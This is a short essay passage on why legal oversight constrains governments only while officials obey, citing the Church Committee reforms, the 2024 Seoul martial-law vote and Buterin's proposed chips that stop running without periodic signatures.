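| Expiry dates, courts and oversight committees | Officials and soldiers who still obey the law |

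The reforms after the Church Committee worked because the FBI still obeyed Congress. They would not have stopped an agency willing to arrest the committee's members. Deleting an encryption key would protect old records even from such an agency, but a government that has taken over can start collecting new ones.

Legal limits can still matter during a takeover, because they help people recognize one. In Seoul in 2024, the vote to end martial law made clear to soldiers which side was breaking the law, though it couldn't physically stop them. This helps only if the people carrying out the orders can hesitate. Buterin's chips would stop by themselves when the signatures failed to arrive, so they wouldn't depend on anyone hesitating. But a government with its own chip factory could make chips without the lock, so the rule would have to cover the factories before any government had a reason to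 evade it.
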